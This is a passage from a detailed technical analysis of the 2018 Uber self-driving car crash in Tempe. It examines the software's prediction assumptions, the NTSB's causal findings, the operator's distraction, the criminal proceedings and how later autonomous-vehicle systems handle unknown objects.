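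Reiter's rule gives correct answers when the database is complete. Information about motion can't be complete at a first detection, because a single position doesn't show whether an object is moving. The software therefore relied most on the static prediction when it had the least evidence for it. Each time the software changed an object's label, it treated the detection as a first one again.

Between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS predicted for at least 1.7 seconds that the pedestrian would stay still, and for at least 1.1 seconds that she would travel along the left lane. It alternated between the two predictions for the remaining 1.2 seconds. She walked more than 2 metres during the longest period in which it predicted she would stay still, from 5.2 to 3.9 seconds before impact. The ADS updated her position during that time, but the NTSB does not describe any step in which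 it checked the old prediction against the new position.

The missing crossing goal is a different sort of gap, because the software treats the goals on its list as all the goals there are. This assumption resembles what Reiter called domain closure. Any developer who uses a list of goals will leave something out. An undetermined speed is easier to handle, because the software has already marked the figure as missing and only has to avoid replacing it with zero.

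### Allowing for where an unknown object might go

Most unidentified things beside a road are stationary, so "static" is a reasonable first guess. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020), Jha, Rushby and Shankar, computer scientists at the research institute SRI International, offer a test for how far a car should rely on such a guess. They argue that a driving system's internal model of the world need not be accurate as long as it is "safely approximate", meaning that any action that looks safe in the model must be safe in reality, though the model may contain dangers that do not exist. ATG's static rule failed this test in Tempe because driving on at 45 mph looked safe in the model but was not.

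A simple way to pass the test is to give an unknown object a region that grows with time:

distance it could move = assumed top speed × time

Suppose the software had assumed that an unidentified object could move at up to 2 metres per second, a brisk walk. At 45 mph, the ADS had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before reaching an obstacle to stop within its limits. An object could move 4.4 metres in that time, so the car would have had to slow for anything unidentified within 4.4 metres of its lane. Herzberg came that close about four seconds before impact, well before the car had to start braking.

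The car would also have to slow down often. On Mill Avenue, only a 1.2-metre bicycle lane separates the car's lane from the right-hand kerb, so it would slow for every unidentified bush, bin or signpost within about 3 metres of that kerb, unless its map already contained the object.

If the software keeps the tracking history, the car has to slow for far fewer objects. If the sensors can locate an object to within 0.2 metres, then after a second of readings the software can calculate its speed to within 0.4 metres per second. An object that appears stationary could then move at most 0.9 metres in 2.2 seconds, which is less than the width of the bicycle lane, so the car could ignore any such object beyond the kerb. The software would have measured Herzberg moving towards the lane at roughly 1.4 to 2.2 metres per second, and the car would have kept slowing. The calculation does not account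 for a person who is standing still and then sets off, which no measurement of past speed can rule out.

In a later talk with the same title as their paper, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) extended this kind of caution to things the sensors can't detect. If a truck blocks the view, the model would include a "ghost" car behind it with a low probability, and later readings would raise or lower that probability. The ghost car leaves fewer safe actions to choose from, but the planner would already have allowed for an actual vehicle pulling out from behind the truck.

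### Predicting the crossing without a label

The software might also have ignored Herzberg's class and simply extrapolated her movement. The NTSB's measurements allow a rough test of how well this would have worked. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact, and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The report gives no distance from the kerb for 3.9 seconds, but the road's dimensions supply one. The road is 51 feet wide, and two 13.6-foot through lanes and a 4-foot bicycle lane lay ahead of her:

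distance from the median kerb = 51 − 2 × 13.6 − 4 = 19.8 feet

speed = (19.8 − 10) / (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.8 feet per second

That is a little under 1.8 metres per second. The car's lane starts 33.4 feet from the median kerb and ends at 47 feet. If Herzberg kept the same speed and direction, then from 3.9 seconds onwards:

distance from the median kerb = 19.8 + 5.8 × (3.9 − time to impact)

| Time to impact (seconds) | Extrapolated distance (feet) | Place on the road | What the log shows |
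|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 29.7 | Left through lane | "Bicycle" predicted to follow the left lane |
| 1.5 | 33.7 | Just inside the car's lane | Partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 35.5 | Inside the car's lane | Fully in the car's path |
| 0 | 42.4 | Slightly right of the centre of the car's lane | Impact |

The damage to the car is also consistent with the extrapolation. It was concentrated slightly towards the passenger side, where the pedestrian would have been if the car was near the middle of its lane.

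Both positions were available by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at a steady 2.7 m/s², well below ATG's limit of 7 m/s².

If her starting position of "about 10 feet" was really 8 or 12 feet, her speed would be 6.9 or 4.6 feet per second, and the extrapolation would still put her inside the car's lane at the time of impact. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2*, an analysis on a consultant's website, considers a constant speed of 6.32 feet per second, which also puts her in the lane, about 44 feet from the median kerb.

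This calculation is approximate. It treats Herzberg and the bicycle as a single point moving at right angles to the road, although the front wheel was probably ahead of her and would have reached each lane first. It ignores the width of the lane markings. It also combines a radar detection with a later lidar one, and a real tracker would have to establish that both came from the same object and then smooth out the errors in each. Even without the radar, though, the lidar detected her from 5.2 seconds before impact, which left 1.3 seconds of readings before she entered the left lane.

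Extrapolation would often be wrong in other situations. People walking towards a kerb usually stop at it, and cars follow bends, so ATG could hardly have predicted their paths without using goals. But Herzberg was already in the roadway when the radar first detected her. Software could use extrapolation as a backup for objects in the roadway and slow the car gently in response, while still using goals for everything else.

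### Removing one assumption at a time

The NTSB gave three reasons why the ADS could not predict Herzberg's path: it did not identify her as a pedestrian, it did not use the tracking history of objects whose class had changed, and it could not assign a goal of jaywalking. The NTSB did not rank these reasons. Changing one assumption at a time and keeping the others gives some idea of how much each mattered.

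| Assumption removed | Probable effect in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Every road user fits one class | Could have prevented the crash if the uncertain object also kept its history |
| Class and map position fix the goal | None if only pedestrians gained a crossing goal |
| A changed class means a new object | Would probably have prevented the crash |
| No known goal means no movement | Some early slowing; the rest is uncertain |
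| Only a predicted conflict is a hazard | Would probably have prevented the crash, with many more slowdowns elsewhere |
| An emergency is often a false alarm | Impact at about 35 mph instead of 39 |
| An attentive operator will act | Depends on how soon something made her look up |

A crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped by itself, because the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Giving the goal to every class might have helped. The ADS labelled her a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. With the illustrative odds used earlier, four sideways steps would have raised the probability of crossing from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent by 2.2 seconds before impact, just as the car was running out of room to stop within its limits.

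Keeping the history would have given the software much stronger evidence. By 2.6 seconds before impact, lidar had tracked her for 2.6 seconds, in which she walked about 4.6 metres sideways. That is more than the width of a lane, so ordinary drifting within a lane could not explain it. During the second when the label stayed "bicycle", the ADS had only 1.7 metres of sideways movement to use, and it kept predicting that she would follow the lane. The longer record would probably have changed the prediction, though a design that gave enough weight to the goal could still have got it wrong. The static rule would still have applied whenever the label was "other".

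If only the static rule had been changed, the car might have begun to slow, because the software labelled Herzberg "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, long enough to measure her speed and predict the crossing. The label then changed to "vehicle", which would have erased her tracking history and with it the reason for slowing.

The car could also have slowed down because its label for Herzberg kept changing, without predicting anything correctly. If it had started slowing at 2 m/s² when the label began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact and about 72 metres away, it would have reached the point of impact about 0.9 seconds later than it did, at roughly 24 mph. Herzberg would have walked another 1.6 metres by then and would probably just have cleared the car. How many needless slowdowns this would cause in ordinary driving depends on how often labels alternated, and the NTSB gives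 no figure for that.

A design that did not assume an attentive operator would have to alert a distracted one early. After the crash, ATG fitted a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The operator in Tempe looked down about 6 seconds before impact, and to stop in time she had to be braking fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact. A chime three seconds after she looked down would have left her about 1.9 seconds to look up and brake fully, while a chime after four seconds would have left about 0.9 seconds, which is probably too little.

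These effects can't be added together, because one assumption can hide the effect of another. Giving pedestrians a crossing goal would not have helped in Tempe only because the software misclassified the victim, and it might still save a pedestrian whom the software classifies correctly.

### Misclassification, poor tracking or a fair trade

Some researchers describe the crash as an ordinary recognition error. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021), a paper about systems such as small emergency-response drones, calls it a notable failure of computer vision. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators and world models, cites it as an example of modular driving systems performing poorly in unfamiliar scenarios. If these descriptions are right, the software may have had suitable categories but applied the wrong ones.

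In ATG's replay, the newer software classified her correctly and early, which supports this reading. But "computer vision" is a loose description, since nearly all the labels in the log came from lidar.

A wrong label does not have to lead to a wrong predicted path. Extrapolating from two positions of an object moving sideways at walking pace gives the same path whether the object is labeled a vehicle or a pedestrian. Misclassification therefore does not explain why the car's response depended so heavily on the label. ATG should have expected wrong labels and designed the later stages to tolerate them.

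Like Ryan, Jha and colleagues put more of the blame on tracking in their 2020 paper. They call the changing labels "flickering" and the loss of history the "deeper harm". They found that the tracker kept a "rather impoverished model of the world" and did not use what the model already contained when a new reading arrived. They argue that a system should be cautious about making large changes to a model based on one reading.

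This criticism is persuasive, but their explanation of the flickering is less so. They attribute it partly to the software preferring one sensor, then another. Lidar supplied every label after the first, so a switch between sensors can't explain most of the changes.

In the log, no sensor identified a pedestrian. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, is therefore wrong to describe the crash as a badly handled trade-off between accuracy and speed, in which different sensors disagreed about whether a pedestrian was ahead and the car did not resolve the disagreement in time. Its better point is that automated vehicles need to reason about how inaccurate their information is. Taking longer to decide improves accuracy only if the software keeps the information it has already gathered, and ATG's software often discarded it.

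The most serious defence of ATG's design is that each of these assumptions reduced false alarms. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real. Braking is worthwhile when:

p × cost of a collision > (1 − p) × cost of braking needlessly

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as one needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that a pedestrian will enter its lane exceeds about 0.1 per cent. A city street may contain dozens of objects with a similar chance of entering the lane, and a car that braked hard for all of them would be unusable.

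Easing off the accelerator for a false alarm does far less harm than braking hard, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability of a real hazard. The risk of false alarms is therefore a weak reason to hold 45 mph towards something in the road that the software has relabelled several times in a second.

### Proposed remedies

Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that can report that an object belongs to none of their known classes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, recommends out-of-distribution detection with a conservative fallback for a group of cases that includes the Uber crash. Such a system flags inputs unlike its training data and acts cautiously when it finds them. ATG's "other" label was a crude form of this detection, but ATG lacked the conservative fallback. Its software treated unknown objects as static, which is close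 to the least cautious response available.

ATG's own researchers were working on unknown objects by 2019. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that groups lidar points into separate objects without needing to know what the objects are. It gives each point new coordinates that place points from the same object close together, then looks for clusters. The abstract gives a reason for the work that is broader than the Tempe crash: most methods cover only a small fraction of the categories robots will meet. The method finds and outlines unknown objects, whereas the problem in Tempe was what the software did after the lidar had detected Herzberg at about 100 metres.

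In an MIT doctoral thesis, Gilpin (2020) proposed another approach, "reasonableness monitors" that use common sense to diagnose and explain errors in each part of a complex machine. An explanation synthesizer reconciles the parts when they disagree. In Tempe, such a monitor might have had a rule that vehicles don't turn into bicycles, or that they don't slide sideways across lanes. Either rule would have shown that something was wrong while there was still time to slow down.

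Commonsense rules can also make a closed-world problem worse. In the 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues give the example of a truck on a freeway with a bicycle painted on its rear. As the car gets closer, it starts to detect a bicycle in its camera images. A higher-level process applies the rule that bicycles are not allowed on freeways and classifies the object as a truck. That is correct, but on Mill Avenue the same reasoning would rule out a crossing pedestrian, because pedestrians are not allowed to cross there. A rule about what people may do is safe for interpreting sensor data only if people nearly always obey it.

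The talk's other proposal, which suits the Tempe crash better, is for the software to keep several candidate models of an object, use each to predict the next sensor readings, and favour the one with the smallest errors. The talk's example is the choice between a bicycle and a pedestrian, because bicycles tend to travel with traffic and pedestrians tend to cross it. Suppose the bicycle model has Herzberg riding up the left lane at 4 metres per second. The model predicts that after half a second she will be 2 metres further up the road, but she has instead moved 0.9 metres sideways, an error of about 2.2 metres. A model of a pedestrian walking across has almost no error. The software can then correct a wrong label using her movement, which ATG's software interpreted according to the label it had already assigned.

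If all the candidates do badly, the system treats the result as a surprise and can increase its uncertainty. Jha and colleagues admit that this doesn't help a system that cannot detect red cars, because it will predict no red cars and observe none, leaving it no error to learn from. Herzberg's case was different because the sensors kept recording positions that contradicted the predictions.

There was still little evidence for this design when they proposed it. The 2020 paper was purely conceptual, and the 2022 slides mention some experimental results but say the approach still needs validation. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) later described the underlying problem more generally, arguing that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by machine learning, so safety has to come from guards and several layers of defence. They present prediction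 checking only as a possible way forward.

### Whether the crossing was "unrepresentable"

Whether ATG's software could represent a midblock crossing depended on how it labeled the object. It could represent one by a pedestrian, provided that it detected the person continually and kept the label. Objects labeled "other" had no goals and the rules made them static, so the software could not represent them as crossing. The published log leaves out the alternative paths, so it is unclear whether the software could represent a crossing by an object it labeled a vehicle or bicycle in a lane.

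The software could have represented Herzberg's crossing if it had classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. This matters in judging ATG because the company had provided for people who cross between intersections, but in a way that depended on the classifier getting a difficult case right and continuing to get it right.

The closed-world reading best fits the static predictions, where the software replaced a missing speed with zero and the planner treated the lane as clear. It fits the missing goals reasonably well. It explains very little about why the software classified lidar data from a woman and her bicycle at times as "vehicle" and at times as "other", which looks like ordinary misclassification. The closed-world assumptions and the wrong labels both contributed to the crash, and fixing either might have prevented it. Developers can't expect to eliminate wrong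 labels, but even with its existing sensors, ATG could have stopped treating unknown movement as no movement.

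## How investigators, researchers and courts explained the crash

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first official explanation, which concerned Herzberg's movements rather than the car's software. After watching video from the car's exterior cameras, Moir told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway", as Phoenix New Times later quoted her. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*, reported that the footage might shift the blame to Herzberg.

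Moir's department had just begun its investigation. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* found it puzzling that she also refused to rule out charges against the operator, since it's hard to blame a driver for a crash that no driver could have avoided. Moir later said that her department "does not determine fault in vehicular collisions". AZ Bike Law, a website on Arizona cycling law, disputed this too, citing the state's manual for crash forms, which instructs police to record who was most at fault.

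According to the car's log, Herzberg was already in the road when the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. This contradicts the early police remark that she suddenly came out of the shadows. Her appearance looks sudden only in the video, which was much darker than the street. The police had changed their minds by June 2018, when their investigators concluded that a driver who was watching the road could have avoided the crash.

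| Date | Source | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Tempe police chief | Herzberg appeared too suddenly for anyone to react |
| May 2018 | NTSB preliminary report | The software recognised the need for emergency braking but could not carry it out |
| Early November 2019 | NTSB supporting documents | The software kept changing Herzberg's label and discarding her history |
| Late November 2019 | NTSB final report | The operator was not watching, and ATG had managed the risks of testing badly |

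### From disabled brakes to changing labels

The NTSB's preliminary report moved attention from the pedestrian to the car. Fortune (2018) began by reporting that the system had detected Herzberg but that the car's automatic braking was disabled. The NTSB had listed the software's changing labels for her, along with "varying expectations of future travel path", but did not mention the lost tracking history or the missing goal. A reader in May 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the software understood the danger but wasn't allowed to brake.

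The November 2019 documents suggested that explanation was incomplete. The software identified the danger so late that even if the car had immediately braked as hard as ATG allowed, it would probably still have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph.

The final report also changed the time at which the system recognized the emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact, without explaining why. A change in the findings about lighting matters more for judging the operator. The preliminary report said that the street lights did not directly illuminate the part of the road where Herzberg crossed, but the final report concluded that there was enough light for the operator to have seen her.

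### What the Board named as the cause

The NTSB's statement of cause has three levels. The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The Board then named three contributing failures at ATG, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
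- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate measures against operators' automation complacency

The last two contributing factors that investigators cited were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum reported that investigators asked whether state bodies had sought any information from developers to monitor the safety of their operations, and learned that the state bodies had collected none.

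The software's failure to predict the crossing appears among the report's 19 findings but not in this statement. In the findings, the Board criticised ATG for not adequately managing "the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The Board reasoned that any system under development will fail sometimes, so the danger depends on what else protects people in the road when it does. On this view, the crash was caused by the lack of protection against a known type of hazard.

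The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. But when a statement puts one person's conduct first and everything else under "contributing," readers can easily take it as a ranking of blame.

### The evidence about the operator

A camera inside the car recorded the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, and the NTSB analysed where she looked. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. She spent 34 per cent of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers more than 500 metres. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue as the crash.

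In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The five-second glance that ended just before impact was therefore fairly ordinary for her that evening.

The camera could not capture what she was looking at, but the video shows her taking a phone from her backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the console. The streaming company's records show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip on public roads.

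Vasquez gave a different account, telling investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet logged no touches in the 19 minutes before the crash, except those connected with one change to manual control at the start of that period. According to Green's *Death By Uber 4*, she has also said that she was using Slack, a messaging app, for work.

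The streaming record and the direction of the safety driver's glances are together strong circumstantial evidence that she was watching the programme, although the record alone proves only that it was playing. The dispute over whether she was watching matters less for explaining the crash than for judging her, because she was looking away from the road on either account.

### Automation complacency

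People tend to watch a reliable system less carefully, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cited evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People show less complacency in simple tasks. The Board had already named inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two crashes involving driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

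If complacency explains Vasquez's behaviour, it was probably trust that she had built up over 73 earlier trips around the route. The car left ATG's garage at 9:14 p.m. and had been on public roads for 39 minutes when it crashed at 9:58, so it must have reached them at about 9:19. The streaming record begins three minutes before the car reached public roads, so a long, dull drive can't alone explain her inattention.

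The Board called the operator's 26.5-second glance a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", and also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, since someone who trusts a machine may deliberately pick up a phone, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. Supervisors can catch and punish deliberate phone use. Discipline helps much less when someone is trying to pay attention and can't keep it up.

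ATG did little to find out whether its operators were watching the road. It told investigators that managers spot-checked the camera footage, but it could not document how often. It said the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and ATG had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

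If the operator had behaved on earlier shifts as she did that night, a supervisor could have found out by watching a few minutes of the recording from any one of those shifts. Nobody has published evidence that she did, so it is uncertain whether regular checks would have caught her. They might still have deterred her, because knowing that someone watched the recordings would have given her a reason to leave her phone in her bag.

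### The Board's case against ATG's safety culture

The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety. ATG employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was responsible both for running the test programme and for deciding whether it was safe.

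Existing policies were also weak in practice. Operators did not individually sign the ban on phones, which was part of a longer booklet. ATG's only communication with operators about fatigue was a memo sent to their supervisors in February 2018. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene.

Some of this evidence is only loosely related to the crash. The Board ruled out impairment and fatigue as factors, so better drug testing would not have saved Herzberg. It treated the testing lapse as a sign of how ATG handled its own rules. The argument is stronger for the camera footage, because poor oversight there could lead directly to an operator looking at her phone.

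Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, limited the automated driving system's own braking in emergencies and taken the second operator out of the car. Each decision had a practical reason, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that each one left more of the work to the remaining operator.

A simple calculation shows why removing safeguards together is worse than it looks. Suppose the ADS misses a hazard, and that each safeguard behind it independently fails to catch a third of such errors:

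| Safeguards behind the ADS | Share of its errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 27 |
| Two | 1 in 9 |
| One | 1 in 3 |

Going from three safeguards to one makes an uncaught error nine times as likely. Real safeguards are not independent, so the actual effect of removing a person could be smaller or larger than the table suggests. Two operators might both be distracted by the same conversation, but the second can also make the first more attentive, as the Board thought.

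Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, whose work the NTSB cited on another point, made a related argument in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They treat the car and its human supervisor as one system:

rate of uncaught errors = rate of ADS errors × chance that the supervisor fails to catch one

An ADS's error rate and the share of errors its supervisor misses can move in opposite directions. If a better ADS makes 5 errors per 1,000 trips instead of 10, but its supervisor misses 20 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent, the rate of uncaught errors is still 1 per 1,000 trips. A developer has to show that the supervisor is effective at the system's current error rate, but ATG had no programme for measuring this.

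Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, accepted the Board's probable cause and extended the idea of complacency from the operator to the company. In his concurring statement, he argued that ATG had dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". He refused to call the crash an accident because, he said, the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place. That is a fair claim about the type of crash, since a distracted operator and a missed pedestrian were both foreseeable, but it doesn't mean that anyone at ATG could have predicted the particular series of labels in the log.

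### Objections to blaming the operator

Green, the consultant behind the Visual Expert website, agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion "astonishing". The Board had explained at length that people are bad at watching a reliable machine and that ATG had put Vasquez in this position, but it then named her inattention as the probable cause. Green thinks the cause lies with those who created her circumstances, because they had more time and knowledge to prevent a death.

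Green suspects that safety agencies use "probable cause" as a technical term for the last event that could have changed the outcome, and "contributing factor" for anything earlier. He traces this usage to Jerome Lederer, an early head of US aviation safety, who equated the probable cause with the proximate one. NHTSA used a similar rule in its survey of crash causes. It assigned the "critical reason" to drivers in 94 per cent of cases but warned that this did not mean they were at fault. The NTSB's report does not define the terms, so Green's reading is an inference, though it fits the order in which the Board listed the operator and ATG.

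Green adds that the Board did not apply the rule consistently, since Herzberg could also have stopped until shortly before the impact. He thinks her behaviour was probably the major cause of the crash, because she could see the car's lights and could have waited as long as she liked. This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. He excuses Vasquez because normal people lose concentration in her circumstances, but judges Herzberg, who was probably impaired, by what a careful pedestrian would have done. He also relies on hindsight and counterfactual reasoning, although he warns against both when investigators apply them to Vasquez.

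Parts of his account of the software are wrong. He says that it finally identified a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but the label was "bicycle". He is also wrong that the ADS failed to recognise that it was outside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds and conditions in which it was designed to operate. The car was inside the ODD as ATG defined it, since it was on a mapped city route at no more than 45 mph in dry weather, and ATG allowed testing at night. The software failed in conditions that ATG had approved, which is arguably a more serious criticism.

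His point about warnings is better. He argues that supervisors expect a system that runs into trouble to alert them in time. The ADS did so in some situations. About 19 minutes before the crash, it warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Operators who get such warnings may come to rely on them, although ATG instructed its operators not to wait for one. The ADS had no warning for an object whose label kept changing, and it delayed its warning of an unavoidable collision until 0.2 seconds before impact.

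The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a complex system they had limited control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. She developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

The term fits Vasquez in some ways. She didn't design the emergency rules, choose to work alone or turn off Volvo's automatic braking. But she could have taken control at any time by touching the brake, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to respond. Her control was limited mainly by how long a person can keep watching a car that drives itself. That limit is a much better explanation for her mind wandering than for her having a television programme on.

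In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, used the Tempe crash to develop a framework with five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The framework does not single out one culprit, which makes it harder to overlook the software or the company. But it also does not rank the sources, and an engineer with limited time needs to know which mattered most.

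### The criminal cases

The decision on criminal charges went to the Yavapai County Attorney because the office in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest over an earlier safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai office announced that it had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation, but it did not publish detailed reasons. It returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended further expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

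The decision came eight months before the NTSB published its final report, so the public had not yet seen the Board's evidence on discarded tracking histories, the missing goal for midblock crossings and ATG's lack of a safety plan. That evidence might not have changed the decision, because proving that a corporation committed a crime is much harder than showing that it designed something badly.

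A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame* describes the four years Lauren Smiley spent following the case for Wired.

Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through criminal negligence. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury and does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Her plea therefore established that she had behaved dangerously, but not how much responsibility she bore for Herzberg's death.

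There was also no trial, so no criminal court tested the evidence about the software. A defence lawyer could have called ATG's engineers and asked them why the software discarded the positions of an object it had relabelled, or why it gave the operator no warning when it began suppressing the brakes. Green argues that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez, because some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. That claim goes further than the NTSB's evidence supports, although the Board's estimate of two to four seconds to respond means that a slow but attentive driver could also have hit her.

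### Who should have caught the error, and why the software made it

Most of these accounts explain why nobody corrected the software's mistake. The design rules explain why it made the mistake. The two explanations are compatible, because the crash needed both:

crash = wrong prediction + no response from the operator + no other system ready to brake

If any of the three had been different, Herzberg would probably have lived, or the car would have hit her more slowly. Which one people call the cause depends partly on why they want an explanation. A prosecutor looks for a person's conduct, a safety board for something it can recommend changing, and a software engineer for a faulty rule.

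The Board's explanation, that Vasquez was looking down and ATG had too few safeguards, would have applied almost unchanged if the ADS had missed a red light instead. It therefore can't account for why the victim was a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block. The design explanation accounts for that well, but it doesn't account for why a trained employee was looking at the console.

The accounts differ on how much the software's error needs explaining. The Board treated errors as normal in a developmental system, which is reasonable for errors in general. But this error followed from rules ATG had written, and engineers could have found it through the kind of hazard analysis Ladkin had in mind, by checking what the software would predict for a pedestrian whose label kept changing.

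The Board's first contributing factor, inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, connects the two explanations. A proper assessment might have led ATG to keep the tracking history, or at least to test at lower speeds with a second person in the car until it fixed the problem. An attentive operator could have saved Herzberg that night, but the software would have kept making the same kind of prediction until someone at ATG changed its rules.

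## Whether later vehicles and standards still make these assumptions

ATG changed several of its rules before it resumed testing. Other companies wrote their own rules, and they publish far less about their software than the NTSB published about ATG's. The evidence on later vehicles comes from developers' descriptions of their own systems, research papers, recall notices, and one crash that engineers examined almost as closely as the one in Tempe.

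### Objects that fit no class

The first assumption, that every road user fits one class, is still common in perception software. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a paper that proposes a detector for unknown objects, says most deployed detectors use a fixed set of categories such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. This claim covers only detectors, and a vehicle may have other software to catch what its detector misses.

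Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks and took over ATG from Uber in early 2021, has described software of that kind. Aurora (2021) wrote that its system tries to account for every sensor reading. It first identifies readings from recognised objects, fixed scenery and known nuisances such as exhaust. It tags whatever is left as generic objects, tracks the ones that move, and predicts each one's path "without knowing what it is". ATG's software in Tempe had treated unknown objects as static.

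The newer version is called the Remainder Explainer. According to Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), it gives each unlabelled object an avoidance score based on its size, probable material and motion, so that a truck steers around a cinder block but not a plastic bag. Outside El Paso, it gave a high score to a charred trailer that partly blocked the truck's lane, and the truck drove around it. This approach is close to what Driscoll suggested after the Tempe crash.

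Aurora says it trained the Remainder Explainer for high recall but gives no error rates for it. Recall is the share of real objects that a system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. In Aurora's examples, a system that finds eight of nine pedestrians has a recall of 89 per cent, and one that reports six parked cars when one of them is a dumpster has a precision of 83 per cent.

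Precision is hard to keep high when real hazards are rare. Suppose a truck passes 1,000 harmless scraps for every dangerous obstacle, and the software classifies 99 per cent of each correctly. It will raise about ten false alarms for every real one, a precision of roughly 9 per cent. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell how often the trucks brake unnecessarily or what score triggers braking.

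The Remainder Explainer works on what the main software has left unexplained, so it might never receive an object that the main software has mislabeled. ATG's software often mislabeled Herzberg as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle". Aurora's main software also tracks each object's movement over time, which should help, but the company doesn't describe what happens to that record when a label changes.

Research suggests that unknown objects are still difficult to track. *WayPOP* (2026) tests this by inserting unusual objects into real recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. It found that current methods perform poorly at locating unknown objects and at recognising them as the same object across moments and camera views. This includes open-vocabulary methods, which can search an image for anything a user can describe in words. However, the inserted objects don't move, so the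 test wouldn't penalise a method for assuming that every unknown object is static.

### Keeping the history when the label changes

The reset is the easiest of ATG's assumptions to avoid. A tracker can store an object's position and velocity separately from its label, so that changing the label does not affect the motion record.

*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that keeps tracking an object when its label changes. As more of the object comes into view, its measured size grows and its label may change several times. In a test, the system produced 51 tracks, of which three (about 6 per cent) were false. It classified 47 of the other 48 correctly, judged by the label each object had for most of its track. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whose narrow outline looked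 like a pedestrian's.

The test is small and uses a fixed sensor, which makes tracking easier than it is from a moving car. Scoring each object by its most common label also hides flickering, because an object with the wrong label 40 per cent of the time still counts as correct. The paper proposes giving the classifier a memory, so that it favours the label that has been most probable over the whole track.

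If there are two possible classes and each reading is right 60 per cent of the time, a system that remembers 25 independent readings and takes a majority vote is right about 85 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller when the readings share a cause of error. The cyclist looked narrow in every reading, and a woman pushing a bicycle would probably have caused similar errors in ATG's classifier for several seconds. A steadier label is therefore useful, but the system also needs predictions that still work when the label is wrong.

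### Forecasting filled space instead of objects

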